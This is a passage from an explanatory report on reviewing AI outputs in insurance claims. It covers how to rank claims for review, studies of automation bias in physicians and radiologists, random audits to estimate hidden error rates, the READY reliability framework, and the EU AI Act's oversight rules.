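A real team would also have to know when to stop reviewing. If it stopped when the method's own estimate of the remaining error reached 5%, physicians would have reviewed a median of 56% of patients, and the true remaining error would be 2.1%. With stated confidence, they would have reviewed 84%. The method keeps its advantage under a realistic stopping rule, but the workload is larger than the headline figure.

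All the samples came from the same 136 patients, so their consistency does not show that the method would work as well elsewhere. The simulation also treated every physician decision as correct. Insurance claims may be harder to group than drug changes, because the important difference between two water claims is sometimes a single sentence in the notes.

### When the number of reviews is fixed

The break-even rule assumes that the insurer can review as many claims as it wants. If its handlers can check only fifty files a day, it should rank claims by the expected benefit of a review, $(1-p)\,r\,L$, and start at the top. If reviews take different amounts of time, it should rank them by benefit per minute instead. If the fiftieth file still has an expected benefit of £20, another £5 review would pay for itself, so the insurer has too few handlers.

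This order can differ from ranking by risk. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of being wrong about the cause of a leak, but the pipe is gone, so a handler would correct an error only 20% of the time. On another claim, the model has a 30% chance of being wrong about the invoice total, and a handler would correct an error 95% of the time. If either error would cost £200, reviewing the first claim is worth £20 and reviewing the second is worth £57.

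Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, compared two review queues on 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong. One queue ranked answers by risk alone. The other multiplied the same risk by the severity of the suspected error and by how easily a reviewer could fix it. With 144 reviews available, both queues caught almost as many errors as possible. But the evidence could directly correct about 43 of the errors in the risk queue, compared with about 102 in the other.

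The researchers constructed these errors themselves, for example by changing a number or overstating a conclusion. They also assigned the values for severity and ease of repair, and used fixed rules to classify errors as repairable. No person reviewed the answers in the main test. The gain depended on the assumed values and disappeared when the researchers raised the inputs for ease of repair by 0.2.

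The second queue also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. The severity-weighted share of errors left rose from 0.55 to 0.67, and in one run the queue included none of the 60 answers that claimed more than the evidence for a finding supported. An insurer that copied this ranking might correct many invoice totals while wrong coverage decisions went uncorrected. The insurer should use the actual amounts at stake for $L$, and hard cases with large losses may need a more experienced handler instead of a lower place in the queue.

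### Agreement-based routing in practice

Many papers propose using sampling agreement, or something close to it, to decide which cases people should review, but few published accounts describe working systems that do this. *A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (2025), for example, describes a design that accepts labels on which several models agree and sends the rest to people. *Assessing confidence in AI-Assisted grading of physics exams through psychometrics* (2025), an exploratory study from ETH Zurich, uses thresholds on uncertainty and other measures to decide which exam grades need human review.

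Systems in production seem to rely more on other signals. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (2026) describes a customer-support system that first suggested actions to human operators and then learned from their responses. A trained critic now helps decide which actions the system can take alone. The system fully automates 45% of sessions, and in a controlled test it cut average handling time from 227 to 139 seconds. The health company Anterior has a model that helps decide whether a health insurer should approve a treatment in advance. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Christopher Lovejoy says the company uses an AI judge and confidence scores to send uncertain cases to stronger models or to clinicians.

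*Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments* (Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of repeated sampling in regular use. In two mathematics courses at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, GPT-5.1 graded each handwritten answer five times. The system took the highest grade as provisional, so that a stray low grade would not harm a student, and flagged answers whose grades differed widely. The researchers found no stable threshold of disagreement that separated harmless variation from real grading errors, so they had a person check every grade. The model's suggestions still saved time, by 23% according to the paper's abstract and 16% according to its introduction.

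## Do people catch the errors, and what happens to outputs that are not flagged?

Suppose the insurer's model decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A score flags 200 claims for review, including 60 of the wrong ones, and the handlers correct 48 of those 60.

| Group | Claims | Wrong decisions | Corrected | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 200 | 60 | 48 | 12 |
| Not flagged | 800 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
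| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 48 | 52 |

Review has cut the error rate from 10% to 5.2%, and most of the remaining errors are in claims that nobody has checked. Even if the handlers corrected every error in their queue, 40 would remain. If a better score put 80 of the errors in the queue and the handlers still corrected 80% of them, 36 would remain.

The flag in this example is fairly good. It leaves 84% of the right decisions and 40% of the wrong ones unflagged, which gives an AUROC of 0.72. The correction rate of 80% may be harder to achieve, because each handler sees the model's decision and its fluent reasons for it before deciding whether to overrule it.

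### Physicians with faulty advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the resulting errors into two kinds. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice despite having contrary information. For example, a handler approves the output "covered" even though the plumber's report of seepage is in the file. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them to. For example, the handler never opens the plumber's report because no prompt appeared. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises an influential 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which attributes over-reliance to how people divide their attention. If so, a handler with a long queue is more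 likely to over-rely on the system than one with a single file.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial, run in Pakistan in mid-2025, that measured the effect with GPT-4o. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult or ignore the model's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

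| | Sound advice on all six cases | Errors in three of the six |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% |

The gap in the reasoning score was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The averages include three cases with sound advice, so the gap on the faulty ones was presumably about twice as large. Some of that gap may come from lacking good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice, because the comparison group had good advice on every case and no group worked without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations lowered their accuracy below what they achieved unaided. The review also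 reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which suggests that the insurer's handlers will catch a wrong invoice total more often than a wrong cause of damage.

### Experts and novices

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) compared ten early-stage radiology residents with ten advanced ones. The residents read 15 invented breast-imaging reports, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and chose what to do next. About half of the estimates were deliberately wrong, by 33 to 80 percentage points.

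*Augmentation or erosion* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Accuracy with correct AI output | Accuracy with wrong AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Early-stage residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 77.3% | 45.3% |
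| Advanced residents (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Inexperienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists (Dratsch and colleagues) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped in both studies, but wrong suggestions barely affected the advanced residents, while they cut the very experienced radiologists' accuracy by nearly half. The studies differ in many ways; for example, the residents read text and the radiologists read images. Trust may also explain part of the gap. The advanced residents saw a wrong estimate in every second case, and their median confidence in those estimates was 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row.

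An insurer's handlers would probably be closer to the radiologists, because they would get little practice in doubting a model that is right on 90% of claims. Senior handlers should take the hardest files, but the insurer shouldn't assume that seniority keeps them from trusting the model when it is wrong.

### When a citation seems to support the wrong answer

The insurer's system would show handlers the passages that the model cited. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested how such passages affect a reviewer. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions on skin disease. They first answered each question alone, then saw the answer from a retrieval system called CORA and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer, and could then keep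 or change their own.

Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which only CORA or only the physician started with the right answer.

| Starting point | Desired outcome | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong | Physician switches to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
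| CORA wrong, physician right | Physician keeps own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer from CORA, physicians gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, even though they had committed to it before seeing CORA's.

The bottom row contains only 48 decisions, and the physicians themselves judged whether the citations looked supportive, after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already found the answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously, in which case the rating would be partly a result of the persuasion rather than its cause. An experiment that assigned good and bad citations at random could settle this.

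In the ceiling claim, a handler who correctly suspected seepage might drop the suspicion after reading the adjuster's mention of a burst pipe. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing designs that show whether a source proves an answer or is merely about the same subject. The insurer could put the date of the burst pipe next to the date of the claim.

With CORA's help, the physicians were no more accurate than CORA alone. Similarly, *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians using GPT-4 did not reliably outperform the model alone. These results are less discouraging for a review queue, because handlers have more to add there than on an average claim. The queue contains the claims on which the model is weakest (30% of them are wrong in the example).

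### Showing the reviewer how uncertain the output is

In a 2026 trial, a visible estimate of reliability did help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues:

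- the model's accuracy on a benchmark, to set their expectations
- a numerical accuracy rating for each recommendation with a coloured traffic light, both based on the average judgement of three models from different families

The physicians given the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial cannot separate the effects of the general figure and the traffic light.

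The gain may also be smaller in practice. The researchers inserted the errors themselves, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Models often share natural errors, and in those cases the traffic light could be green on a wrong answer.

Explanations have a weaker record of helping people catch errors. *AI Consilium* summarises an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations lowered clinicians' accuracy and visual explanations did not remove the effect. One likely reason is that an explanation comes from the same system as the error, whereas the ratings in Qazi and colleagues' trial came from other models.

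### Does the absence of a flag lower scrutiny?

None of these experiments directly measured how carefully people read an output without a flag. This matters if handlers sign off every letter and the program only highlights the doubtful ones, but not in the 1,000-claim example, where nobody reads the unflagged claims.

Indirect evidence suggests that reassurance lowers scrutiny. When the AI estimate wrongly gave a low risk for a malignant case, early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing the next step fell from 92% to 48%. Advanced residents showed no such fall. A missing flag is a weaker signal than an explicit low number, so its effect may be smaller. But handlers who have learned that the flagged files are the bad ones have good reason to hurry through the rest.

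Ordinary practice may also be less worrying than the experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in real clinics, compared the notes of physicians who had help from a chatbot with those of physicians who did not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the physicians did not copy the chatbot's content wholesale, but doesn't show whether they would have caught a wrong statement.

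The insurer could measure both effects by planting known errors in its own files, as the medical trials did. If handlers correct 80% of the planted errors in highlighted files and 50% in plain ones, the highlighting may be drawing their attention away from the plain files. The insurer could check this by comparing the 50% with the share handlers correct when no files are highlighted. It should plant only a few errors, so that handlers don't become unusually suspicious, and remove them before any letter goes out.

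### Which errors stay in the unflagged group

Suppose the insurer uses the agreement score, and 35 of the model's 100 errors are self-consistent. These claims have the highest possible score, so they come last in the review order, and all 35 are among the 800 unflagged claims. They make up 35% of all errors but 88% of the 40 that are not flagged.

Over time, the review process can hide errors in the claims that are not flagged. Handlers see only the errors where the model gave inconsistent answers, so if the insurer uses their corrections to update its scoring program, the update will reflect only those errors. A method that estimates risk from past reviews, such as the one tested on cancer records, would have no record of mistakes that never reached a reviewer. The reviewed claims also give a poor estimate of the overall error rate, since 30% of them are wrong, compared with 5% of the others.

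### Estimating the hidden error rate with a random audit

To learn how many errors are in the unflagged group, the insurer has to check some of its claims regardless of their scores. It draws $n$ claims at random, and handlers find $e$ errors among them. For a group of $N$ claims, the estimates are

$$\hat p = \frac{e}{n}, \qquad \text{errors in the group} \approx N\hat p$$

If an audit of 100 claims finds five errors, the estimated rate is 5%, or 40 errors in the 800. The estimate is rough, as the exact 95% confidence intervals show:

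| Claims audited | Errors found | Plausible long-run error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 200 | 10 | 2.4% to 9.0% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% |

Auditing 50 claims a week would reach the last row in eight weeks, as long as the model and the mix of claims stay the same. An audit that finds no errors is also informative. With 95% confidence, the true rate is then at most

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

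which is about 3% for 100 claims. With the insurer's costs, review pays for itself above an error rate of 3.1%, so a confirmed rate of 5% would mean that the threshold lets too much through.

An audit has to select files at random to work. If handlers choose the files, they may pick short ones, which are probably easier for the model as well. The insurer can still audit some types of claim, such as escape of water, more heavily if it estimates the error rate for each type separately and weights the results by the number of claims of that type.

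Auditors are also subject to automation bias. If they see the model's decision and miss one error in five, the audit will find a rate of 4% when the true rate is 5%. They should decide from the file alone and record their answer before the program shows them the model's. A second handler can settle the disagreements, since some will be the auditor's mistakes.

### Evaluating the model and its reviewers together

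READY, a framework that Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, published from the company Scale AI in September 2026, treats the model and its reviewers as one system. If $C$ is the share of outputs that pass without review, $a$ the share of those that are right, and $h$ the share of reviewed outputs that are right after review, the reliability of the whole system is

$$R = C\,a + (1-C)\,h$$

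In the 1,000-claim example, 760 of the 800 unflagged decisions are right. After review, 188 of the 200 flagged decisions are right, including 140 that were already right before review. The formula gives an overall accuracy of $0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.94$, or 94.8%.

READY has three steps:

1. Run the agent on cases with known answers and record a score for each.
2. On one half of the cases, find the threshold that meets a target for $R$ with the least review, allowing a safety margin.
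3. Fix that threshold and test it on the other half. The system qualifies only if the lower end of a confidence interval for $R$ reaches the target.

Chatrath and colleagues applied this to 16 agents and 750 audits of patient records. A typical question was whether a patient in intensive care had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The score was the agent's stated confidence, the target was 76%, and the safety margin was five points. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, shows how many unreviewed outputs were wrong.

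| Agent's model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Sent to review | Reliability with review | Wrong among unreviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 22% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | None unreviewed |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4's outputs needed a third more review because its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. GLM-5.2 did not qualify because its estimate was barely above the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated confidence took only five values, and it met the target only when people reviewed every output.

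Comparing agents at a single target can mislead. Qwen-3.7-Plus had the highest AUROC of the 16 agents (0.711), but 61.9% of its outputs needed review, compared with 33.9% for MiniMax-M3, which was equally accurate without review. Qwen needed more review because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required.

The larger weakness is that no person reviewed any of these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that 90% of reviewed outputs would be right, which is why Gemini 3.1 Pro's reliability is exactly 90%. But the agents send their hardest cases to review, and the trials with physicians give little reason to expect 90% accuracy on those. The framework does include the lowest review accuracy at which a system still qualifies, which is 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An insurer can replace the assumed 90% with its own handlers' success rate.

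The target was also low. At a target of 85%, every agent had to send more than 90% of its cases to people.

### The legal duty of oversight in the EU

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the provider must design such a system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware that they may over-rely on the output, a tendency the article calls automation bias. For some biometric identification, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, as *EU AI Act human oversight* explains.

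Article 14 does not apply yet. Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The law firm Steptoe confirms in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives two new dates:

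- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act
- 2 August 2028 for AI built into the regulated products that Annex I covers

The insurer would first have to establish whether its claims system counts as high-risk at all.

Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough to prevent it. In the 2025 trial, faulty advice lowered physicians' scores even though they had taken an AI course. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the insurer, not the company that built the model, decides whether a handler has five minutes or thirty for a file.
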